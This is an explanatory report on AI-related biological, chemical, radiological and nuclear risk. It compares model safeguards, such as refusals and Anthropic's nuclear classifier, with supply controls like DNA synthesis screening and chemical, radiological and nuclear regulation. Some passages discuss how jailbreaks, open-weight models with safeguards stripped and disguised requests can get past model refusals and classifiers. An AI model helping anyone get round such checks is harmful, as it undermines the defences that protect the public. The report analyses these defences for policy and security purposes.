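Biological design tools are specialised AI models, separate from chatbots, that design or predict proteins, genomes or other biological material. Scientists use them for work such as developing medicines, but few have documented safeguards. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers at six universities, including Johns Hopkins, Oxford and Stanford, have warned that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. The researchers said that other parts of the life sciences would not tolerate this.

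The safeguards developed for chatbots do not transfer easily to biological design tools. Someone who asks a chatbot for help usually describes the task in words, which a classifier can read. A design tool may receive only a biological sequence or a set of desired properties and return a sequence, so there may be no conversation to monitor and no stated purpose to question. If users run the tool on their own computers, the developer also has no accounts to ban.

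These tools are becoming more powerful. In August 2026, a Stanford team reported that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. Other experts worry most about training data. A model trained on data linking a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or evades immunity could make dangerous pathogens easier to create, so withholding such data may be a more practical safeguard than teaching the model to refuse.

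Used alone, a specialised tool does one job and does not plan or act by itself, so some experts think such tools are safer than general-purpose agents. But an agent can operate a specialised tool or build one. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt published tools from the papers describing them. A developer that keeps its tool's files private but publishes a detailed paper may therefore be protecting less than it expects. The venom case raises a similar problem, since a person who has built a design tool with Claude's help may no longer need Claude to use it.

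Testers who examine a chatbot and a design tool separately could miss what someone can do with both. The chatbot can supply the programming and scientific judgement needed to use the tool, which can produce designs that the chatbot could not produce alone. A more realistic test would give the chatbot the best available tools and measure what they can do together. That test would still measure only the quality of a design on a computer, and someone would have to make the design in a laboratory before it could hurt anyone.

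## What do controls on biological materials and services stop?

Laboratories that need DNA or RNA made to a particular design often order it online from companies called synthesis providers. This has sped up vaccine development and lets small teams do work that once required a major institution. It also gives the provider a chance to stop a dangerous order before making the material.

Synthesis screening means checking what customers order and who they are. The idea is much older than the current concern about AI. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists first built a virus by chemical synthesis. Private companies developed screening software over the next few years. In 2009, leading providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on common checks, and in 2010 the US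 government issued its first guidance, which was voluntary.

### From order to delivery

The customer sends the provider a sequence, a string of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA or RNA. Software compares it with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A match does not prove that the order is dangerous, because related organisms share many genes and researchers need parts of pathogens to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests.

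The provider also checks the customer, because a sequence that is routine for a vaccine laboratory could be alarming if the buyer has no laboratory. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even a basic check should cover the customer's institutional email address, affiliation and delivery address. For a riskier order, the provider can ask to see licences, or ask the biosafety officer at the customer's institution whether it approved the work.

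Software cannot settle every case, so staff review the doubtful ones. They may ask what the material is for, then approve the order, refuse it or report it. Zakaria and colleagues want providers to report suspicious orders instead of silently refusing them. If a provider only refuses, the authorities never learn that someone tried to place the order.

Finally, the provider keeps records of the order, the customer and the screening result. Investigators can use these to trace a threat to its source, even if the order raised no concern when the provider shipped it. Knowing that orders can be traced may also deter some people from placing them.

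The provider makes the same checks whether the customer used Claude, an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, a biological design tool, a textbook or none of these. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer therefore does not by itself get an order past the provider. Similarly, Anthropic did not weaken these checks when it went eleven months without classifiers on its contractors' conversations.

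### Who screens, and how well

Outside a few special cases, no law makes providers screen, and many apparently don't. Zakaria and colleagues cite a global survey that found publicly identifiable screening at 69 of more than 700 known providers. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries said the companies they used did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules on DNA synthesis.

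These figures may understate coverage, because some providers may screen without saying so and the largest ones are more likely to take part. The consortium estimated in 2017 that its members had about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, which could be consistent with the lower figure because it measures capacity rather than the number of companies. But an attacker needs only one provider that doesn't screen, so the number of companies without screening matters even if their market share is small.

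Providers that do screen orders use different lists of dangerous sequences and different rules for when a person should review an order, so one company may refuse what another would ship. An international standard published in 2024, ISO 20688-2, gives them a common reference, but no country has to adopt it. In a covert test that Zakaria and colleagues describe, most providers, including most consortium members, filled orders they should have questioned.

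Screening also relies heavily on lists of known threats. A list works well for a recognised pathogen, but a new design may not resemble anything on it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that policies built around lists could quickly become obsolete as AI design tools improve. Providers can respond when researchers find weaknesses. Franz (2026) notes in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* that a 2025 study in *Science* led them to improve their screening. Software may eventually be able to predict what a sequence does instead of only comparing it with known ones.

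*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, the nonprofit that helped to fund the Active Site trial. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the second target applies only to companies that screen, meeting both would mean that about 72% of all companies screened well. That would be a large improvement on today, but more than a quarter of companies would still have weak screening or none.

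### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA or RNA in the user's own laboratory. Researchers don't have to wait for a delivery, but they also bypass the outside company that would have examined each order. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine, but that check cannot show what the owner will make with it years later or who else may use it.

A benchtop synthesiser therefore needs to do some of the screening itself. US guidance from 2023 recommends that manufacturers verify their customers and have the equipment identify sequences of concern before making them. The guidance is summarised in *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* by ASPR, the part of the US health department responsible for emergency preparedness. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* (2025) proposes adding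 security certification before a machine goes on sale, protection against tampering, secure records of everything it makes, and a duty to report any resale to the government.

Export controls already cover some of the more capable machines, but manufacturers have reported breaking them without realising it. The controls also don't apply to sales within the country where a machine is made.

### From voluntary guidance to a rule for grant holders

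The United States first made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research in April 2024, through the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, issued by the White House science office. Funding recipients could buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from companies that followed the framework. Those companies had to attest that they followed it, but nobody routinely tested whether their screening worked.

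The framework had two stages, planned to start on 26 April 2025 and 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026). The second stage would have covered shorter sequences, and sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity even if they did not come from a listed organism.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the planned start of the first stage, President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also called for a strategy to extend screening to research without federal funding. The deadline passed in August with no new rules. The National Institutes of Health said it would keep following the 2024 version, while other organisations stopped implementing it until they knew what would replace it.

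The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the new national policy will come into force in stages and take full effect in October 2027. It still works through federal funding, but it asks much more of suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

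- send orders through a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- confirm who its customers are
- report suspicious orders to federal authorities
- keep records for at least eight years

The most important change may be that suppliers no longer certify themselves. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and run its own red-team tests of suppliers and their screening systems. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins argue that a mandate could become a compliance exercise that adds little security if there are no reliable ways to measure what a screening system catches.

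The policy also closes part of the gap for benchtop machines. The 2024 framework covered their sale, but new machines will have to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back machines already in laboratories or offer trade-ins, but does not require it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out this weakness to *Science*, 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("New US rules on synthetic DNA").

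Grant holders have good reason to comply, because a violator can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities may want to control these purchases centrally instead of leaving them to each laboratory.

But privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone because running two systems would be awkward, but it doesn't have to. One that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy is also easier to change than a law, and NIST's work on it depends on available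 funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time with an uncertain budget.

### What Congress might add

The Congressional Research Service notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) that no single federal law governs biosafety and biosecurity. The only enforceable legal penalties it identifies come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain pathogens and toxins but not synthetic DNA in general.

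On 29 January, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S.3741) to change this. The bill would cover any company that sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whoever pays for the research. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules on screening orders and customers, and would have to review the rules at least every two years. Inspectors would audit suppliers and test them at random, and courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company.

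The bill is also meant to limit the burden on ordinary research. Suppliers could offer faster reviews to universities and other institutions with a good record, and clearly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks. Suppliers could ask the government for help with screening results they could not interpret. The bill would also create a way for suppliers to share information about worrying orders while protecting customers' privacy, so officials would not have to rely on what each company sees on its own.

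S.3741 is still in the Senate Commerce Committee. A related House bill, H.R.10197, dates from 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills into one law that also covers US suppliers' sales to foreign customers. The current Congress has almost no time left to do this before it ends in early January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

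A more modest bill, H.R.3029, has got further, passing the House on 20 July 2026. It supports the development of voluntary standards, which the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's summary, *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, describes as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". Better standards would help suppliers that already want to screen, but would not change the incentives of a company that skips screening to save money.

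### Rules in the states and in Europe

Since 2022, California has had a law covering the gene synthesis companies that supply its two state university systems. Legislators there introduced a broader bill in February 2026, and New York legislators introduced one in January 2025. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. It would also require companies to report suspicious transactions and build screening into benchtop machines. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

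Britain relies on voluntary guidance. The government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, recommends ways to check sequences and customers and to handle suspicious orders, including for benchtop equipment. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025*, a supporters' summary of the US bill, says the British government has promised to consider mandatory screening.

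| Measure | Who has to comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and the suppliers they use | Issued; full effect in October 2027 |
| US bill S.3741 | Anyone selling synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to US customers | In committee |
| US bill H.R.3029 | Nobody, because the standards would be voluntary | Passed by the House |
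| California's 2022 law | Suppliers to two state university systems | In force |
| EU Biotech Act | Every business making or selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published |

The EU proposal would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue, while the US bill, S.3741, would cap them at $750,000. The two limits are equal for a company with revenue of $15 million, but for one with revenue of $500 million, the EU limit would be $25 million, more than 30 times the US limit. A large company might tolerate a $750,000 fine, though it would probably care more about losing its approved status and the customers who depend on it.

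National rules can affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins say US customers buy about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and think a rule covering every company that sells to those customers could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. Foreign companies would have to screen to keep their American customers, and many would presumably use the same system for everyone else. China has no national screening policy, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI already belong to the consortium and state that they follow its standards. Companies that sell only within countries without rules would not have this incentive to screen.

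### The open letter and the objections

On 3 June 2026, a group of scientists, technologists and security experts published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record keeping mandatory. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists among the signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, former officials of both parties, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA.

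In the full text, which GEN published as *Open Letter* (2026), the signatories call the evidence about present biological threats from AI "genuinely mixed", but point out that models are improving quickly and could erode the knowledge barriers that have held attackers back. They also argue that people can support screening whatever their view of AI, because scientists and governments recognised the case for it decades ago. They want Congress to act this session and suggest that states consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines to avoid conflicting laws.

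Support is unusually broad, but some of the signatories had little to lose, because the law would put duties on DNA suppliers and equipment makers, not on AI companies. The suppliers' support is more informative, since they would have to obey the rules. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks have all endorsed S.3741. However, large suppliers that already screen would have fewer new costs than competitors that don't, so their endorsement is weak evidence of how a small company would cope.

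The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost of screening modest but says that some companies, in the United States and elsewhere, skip it to save money. They can then offer lower prices and faster delivery than competitors that screen. Supporters of a mandate cite this as a reason to require every company to bear the cost. Zakaria and colleagues also cite studies of Britain and the EU in which the expected benefits of screening exceeded its costs, though such estimates depend on the assumed likelihood of a very damaging attack.

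Even a modest cost can be a burden for a small company. If a screening system costs $50,000 a year regardless of volume, a supplier with 100,000 orders a year pays 50 cents per order, while one with 1,000 pays $50. Mehta and Hopkins accept that rules could entrench large companies in this way. They recommend expanding the market for specialist firms that screen for many suppliers, so that a small supplier can buy the service instead of building its own.

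Researchers and their institutions would also bear some of the burden. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the November policy but expects it to give biosafety officers an enormous amount of extra work. If they cannot keep up, legitimate orders will take longer or the reviews will become superficial. Monrad and colleagues' targets for 2030 cover low cost and little friction for legitimate customers, as well as coverage and accuracy.

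Franz argues that, contrary to some people's worries, strict rules are more likely to help American biotechnology compete than to hurt it if they apply to everyone who sells to US customers, because foreign companies would then face the same costs or lose access to the world's largest market. The argument is much weaker for a rule that covers only federally funded buyers, and weaker still in export markets, where an American supplier that screens may have to compete with a foreign one that doesn't.

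### Pathogens and laboratories for hire

Synthesis screening does not stop someone who can get a dangerous organism another way, but other rules restrict access to existing samples. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, US laboratories that possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins must register with the government, and people who handle these materials must pass a security check. These rules protect better against outsiders than against approved insiders, and like synthesis screening, they depend on a list of what counts as dangerous.

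The government also restricts what scientists may do with pathogens. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research. The director of the National Institutes of Health said the policy treats some research as too risky to pursue, including dangerous gain-of-function work (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). Researchers, institutions and funders must all assess the risks and are accountable for how they report them.

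This policy applies when researchers plan to make or modify an organism in the laboratory that meets the definition of dangerous gain of function, even if the idea came from a computer tool such as an AI model. According to the Congressional Research Service, it does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing biological design tools, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved. The screening policy is similarly limited, because it gives duties to DNA suppliers and their customers but not necessarily to AI developers.

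Contract laboratories carry out experiments for paying clients. In an automated or "cloud" laboratory, the client can send instructions over the internet and machines do much of the work. NTI's *Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology* warns that these laboratories can turn digital designs into physical experiments at a speed and scale that existing safeguards were not designed for. Unlike DNA suppliers, which provide only material, contract laboratories can also provide the equipment and practical skill that novices in the uplift trials often lacked.

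A contract laboratory can use the same kinds of checks as a DNA supplier. It can confirm who the client is, ask what the experiment is for, have a specialist review unusual requests and keep records. Its staff may be better able to judge a request because they can see the planned work as well as the materials. Automation could weaken this safeguard if requests go straight to the machines without a person reading them.

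The rules for contract laboratories are less developed than those for DNA suppliers. If a contract laboratory buys DNA, the supplier may check the laboratory without learning anything about the client behind the order. A well-known laboratory would pass that check easily, so the protection works only if the laboratory vets its own clients.

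## What do controls on chemical, radiological and nuclear materials stop?

Governments controlled chemical, radioactive and nuclear materials long before anyone screened DNA orders. The controls include treaties between states and national laws that bind the companies, hospitals and individuals handling the materials. How strict the rules for a material can be depends largely on how many people need it for lawful work.

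### Chemical weapons and ordinary chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its 193 member states from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. The ban covers every toxic chemical unless someone has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in an amount that fits that purpose. A newly invented chemical weapon is therefore illegal even if it is not on any list.

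The convention's inspections do rely on lists. It sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules, according to their danger and their peaceful uses:

| Schedule | Peaceful uses | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few or none | A member may hold no more than one tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research and protection |
| 2 | Some, usually on a modest scale | Members declare sites above set amounts, and may not trade these chemicals with non-members |
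| 3 | Large-scale industry | Members declare sites above higher amounts, and need assurances about use before exporting to non-members |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects sites to check its members' declarations. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023. But declarations can be false or incomplete. The organisation's investigators found that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons after Syria joined the organisation in 2013.

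The convention binds states, so each member has to make the same acts a crime for people under its authority. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state, including those outside the convention, to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to get chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also requires states to control the related materials.

Export controls cover international sales. In the Australia Group, 42 countries and the European Union agree on common lists of chemicals and equipment that need an export licence. The group's agreements are not legally binding, and each government decides on licences under its national law. Licensing officials can ask who the buyer is and what the goods are for. Many members also require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or the government warns, that the buyer may want them for a weapon.

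Some countries also control domestic sales. In Britain, a member of the public needs a Home Office licence to buy or keep certain poisons and ingredients for explosives, and sellers must report suspicious transactions and significant thefts. These rules cover a small share of the chemicals on sale. A government could not control every hazardous chemical this way, because too much of the economy depends on them. The US Department of Homeland Security estimates that chemicals go into 96% of the goods the country manufactures.

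### The lapsed US programme for chemical sites

Some of the largest stocks of dangerous chemicals are at factories and warehouses. From 2007, the US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required the riskiest sites to protect themselves against theft and attack. The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios (2023) reported.

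Congress had still not restored the programme in September 2026, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the consequences. GAO's *Chemical Security* explains that the programme had covered about 3,200 (7%) of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) chose them mainly by the quantity and concentration of the dangerous chemicals they held. Each site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order a site to correct its failings.

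Sites also had to have staff, and unescorted visitors to restricted areas, checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. Companies cannot do this themselves because they have no access to the list. When the programme ended, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people. Over the programme's life, CISA found 13 people who were on the list.

That is about one person in 38,000, but the checks cost only around $500,000 a year, or about a dollar for each person covered. Over eight years, that comes to roughly $300,000 for each match. A match does not prove that someone was planning an attack, and nobody can count the people the checks discouraged from applying for a job.

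CISA officials and the companies that GAO interviewed called the loss of these checks the most serious result of the lapse. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, which might use existing federal vetting schemes. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation, arguing that it no longer has the legal framework for the checks. CISA also said that it could not predict how many sites would join a voluntary scheme, and that it would have to protect a lot of personal data.

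Site owners now decide what security they need. CISA still offers free training and guidance, but it has stopped most of its visits to assess sites. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025. Its last documented assessment of risks to the whole sector dates from 2015. It finished a draft of a new one in February 2025, but has put it on hold while the administration reviews the policy behind it.

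It is hard to say how much more dangerous the lapse has made the country, because CISA has not studied this and no longer keeps the old inspection records in a form that GAO could use. GAO spoke to only six companies and three trade associations, whose views may not be typical. Some sites have probably kept most of their protections, since a theft or an attack would be a disaster for the owner too. The Chemical Weapons Convention and US export controls still apply.

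### Radioactive sources

Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and companies use them to sterilise medical equipment and inspect metal structures. These sources have far fewer users than hazardous chemicals do, so governments can license each user. But the sources have to be where patients and workers need them, so governments cannot keep them all in a few heavily guarded places.

The main international rules for radioactive sources are in a code of conduct from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency sorts sources into five categories by how badly they could hurt someone who handled them without protection. Under the code, governments should license users, keep a national register of the most dangerous sources, protect them from theft and make sure someone is responsible for them when they are no longer useful. Exporting countries should also check that the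 recipient has permission to hold the source. Most governments have promised to follow the code, but it is not a treaty and the IAEA cannot enforce it.

National law makes the rules binding on hospitals and companies. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a state regulator licenses them. For the two most dangerous categories of radioactive source, the licence holder must check the background of anyone who will have unsupervised access, be able to detect and respond to intruders, and plan with the local police. A national database tracks each of these sources from manufacture or import until disposal or export.

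A government can also reduce the number of radioactive sources. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has helped hospitals replace some of their radioactive equipment with X-ray machines. An X-ray machine contains no radioactive material to steal, so this protection doesn't depend on guards or paperwork.

### Nuclear material

Very few facilities can produce material for a nuclear weapon, and governments own or closely supervise them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, all members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA monitor all their nuclear material. This monitoring, called safeguards, works much like a financial audit:

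*expected stock = opening stock + material received or produced − material sent away or used up*

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and sends away 30, it should have 90. Inspectors compare that figure with what they measure and look into any discrepancy. They also use seals, cameras and samples from the site, so they don't have to rely on the plant's own accounts. Many countries have accepted an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places to help them look for undeclared activities.

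Safeguards are meant to detect a government that secretly diverts nuclear material to weapons, and they do not stop thieves. Each state is responsible for its own guards, barriers and secure transport. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, as amended in 2016, requires its members to protect civilian material in use, storage and transport, and to make stealing it a crime. Countries that supply nuclear technology coordinate their export rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which resembles the Australia Group.

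These arrangements have large exceptions. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian material the IAEA may inspect, and neither the safeguards nor the physical protection convention covers their military material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A member can also stop cooperating, as Iran did in 2025 after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites. The IAEA could then no longer verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

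These are all problems with governments. A private group would still have to get material that states guard more closely than almost anything else.

### How much model tests matter for each kind of weapon

In a simple model, an attacker succeeds only by both obtaining the material and doing the technical work:

*chance of success = chance of obtaining the material × chance of doing the work with it*

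Suppose an AI model raises the second chance from 10% to 30%. The table uses invented numbers to show how much difference this makes when the material is nearly impossible, difficult or fairly easy to obtain.

| Chance of obtaining the material | Success without AI | Success with AI | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
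| 1 in 2 | 5% | 15% | 10 |

The AI model triples the chance of success in every row, but the increase in the last row is 5,000 times the increase in the first. A test that reported only the multiple would not show this difference. A worrying test result should therefore count for more when the material is easier to get. The harm from a success matters too, and a nuclear explosion could be so destructive that even a tiny increase in its probability would deserve attention.

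By this reasoning, tests of what models know should matter more for chemical weapons than for radiological or nuclear ones. Supply controls have to let most chemical sales through, so preventing misuse depends more on refusals and classifiers. That makes it hard to justify judging chemical risk by biological results, as developers often do.

Radiological tests deserve intermediate weight. The uplift that Amazon found in radiological planning would be more alarming in a country with weak licensing of radioactive sources than in one that tracks every dangerous source.

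For nuclear weapons, a model's high score is weak evidence of danger from an individual or a small group, because they would almost certainly never get the material. For a government that already has it, the first chance in the formula is close to one, so help with the technical work could matter a great deal. A useful test of nuclear misuse would therefore measure how much a model could help a state's scientists.

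OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI models' biological and chemical abilities, but not their nuclear and radiological ones. An earlier draft tracked all four in a single category. The 2025 version moves nuclear and radiological abilities to a "Research Category", for which OpenAI promises further study but sets no thresholds. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to realise in the same way without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

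OpenAI does not specify which of these conditions the nuclear and radiological risks fail. Measuring them is obviously difficult because so much nuclear knowledge is secret. OpenAI says that if a model proved able to help, it would strengthen the safeguards in consultation with the US government. The law may not let the company set these domains aside completely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in places such as California and the EU, lists all four domains among the risks the company manages.

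### The nuclear classifier

NNSA and Anthropic have found a way for a government to share some secret knowledge with a developer. The agency began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that nobody had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment before.

Anthropic built its nuclear classifier from a list of warning signs that NNSA supplied after a year of testing. The signs distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

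The two sides then had to check the classifier, but NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took some example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. They repeated this several times to improve the classifier's accuracy.

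In preliminary tests announced in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. All its mistakes were therefore missed weapons prompts. The missed prompts were 5.2% of the weapons prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts in the test must have concerned weapons.

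FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. On a service where almost every conversation is harmless, the same error rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 conversations.

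The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which looks at several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier has worked well in practice, but gives no error rates for real use. The only successful catch it describes was of its own red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running. Their prompts were deliberately worrying, so probably easier to catch than a careful attacker's.

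The classifier may also not be needed. Anthropic itself leaves nuclear weapons out of its main weapons analysis because the materials are so hard to get. A model trained on public text should not have learned secret designs, so much of what the classifier blocks may be available in a library. But a model might combine public facts into something sensitive, and only people who know the secrets can tell when it has. That could justify a classifier that costs little and rarely disrupts legitimate use, but the published figures do not show that this classifier has prevented any harm.

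Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could work with NNSA in the same way. But the partnership is voluntary, and an unrelated dispute over military uses of Claude put it at risk. On 27 February 2026, during the dispute, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology.

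The Arms Control Association reports that a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March in its lawsuit against the Defense Department. Anthropic can keep the classifier running without NNSA, but if the cooperation ended, the company would find it hard to tell whether newer models could give dangerous help that the agency's list of warning signs did not cover.

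## How should model tests and supply controls be combined?

Model safeguards limit who can get dangerous knowledge, and supply controls limit who can get the materials. Few specialists think either is enough. According to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), a group writing in *Science* that year argued that developers' promises to test their models were important but insufficient alone, and that DNA suppliers should also screen their customers. Specialists agree less about how much protection the two provide together and which should come first when money and time are short.

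### Why defences should fail for different reasons

Suppose two defences each stop 90% of attempts. If getting past one makes it no easier to get past the other, 10% of attempts pass the first defence and 10% of those pass the second:

*0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%*

Now suppose that 5% of attempts can defeat both defences, perhaps because both trust the same false document. If each defence still stops 90% overall, it lets through another 5% of all attempts, which is about 5.26% of the remaining 95%. The share that gets past both is

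*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 × 0.0526 ≈ 0.053, or 5.3%*

More than five times as many attempts now succeed, although testing either defence alone would give the same result as before. Adding a third defence that stops 90% of attempts would hardly help if the same 5% could defeat it too, since about 5.0% would still get through. If the third defence failed for unrelated reasons, only about 0.5% would get through.

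Testers can look for a shared weakness by trying the same attempts on both defences. If 100 out of 1,000 attempts get past each defence, about ten should get past both by chance, so a count of 53 would be strong evidence of a shared weakness. But the average success rate across these attempts understates the danger from a skilled attacker, who doesn't choose methods at random and will use a shared weakness every time if they know about it.

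A model's refusals and its classifiers both depend on what the user writes, so a well-disguised request might get past both. A DNA supplier examines the sequence and the customer, which gives it a chance to catch someone who has got past every safeguard on a model. Model safeguards and supplier checks can still share weaknesses. An insider at a respected laboratory might pass both a developer's vetting for trusted access and a supplier's customer check, because both rely on the employer's reputation. If developers and suppliers worked from the same list of known pathogens, both could miss a new threat.

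These figures describe a single attempt. Someone with a 1% chance of success each time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If reporting means that each attempt also carries a 10% chance of the authorities catching the attacker, the chance of succeeding before being caught is only about 9%, however long the attacker keeps trying. A supplier that reports suspicious orders therefore provides much more protection than one that refuses them without reporting them.

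### RAND's strategy

RAND applied this reasoning to AI and biological weapons in *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (August 2026). ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that the strategy has nine overlapping measures in four classes, so that one measure can catch an attacker who gets past another. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes what the classes are meant to do. The examples in the table come from the strategy or from its lead author, Steph Guerra.

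| Class | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Keep dangerous knowledge and tools from people who would misuse them | Restricted access to the most sensitive biological data |
| Materials | Make it harder to get what a weapon requires | Screening of DNA and RNA orders |
| Detection | Notice signs of misuse early | Combining warning signs from companies and agencies |
| Deterrence | Persuade attackers not to try | Public health systems that can contain an outbreak quickly |

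RAND's strategy covers only attacks about ten times as harmful as the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and concentrates on preventing the release of a pathogen. That excludes almost every modern biological attack. Most of these attacks used substances such as anthrax or ricin, which harmed dozens of people at a time and did not spread from person to person (Guerra, 2026, *Newly created viruses are a warning*). California's law, by contrast, counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as a catastrophe. RAND's choice of measures may therefore be a poor guide to preventing smaller attacks, and it was never meant for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

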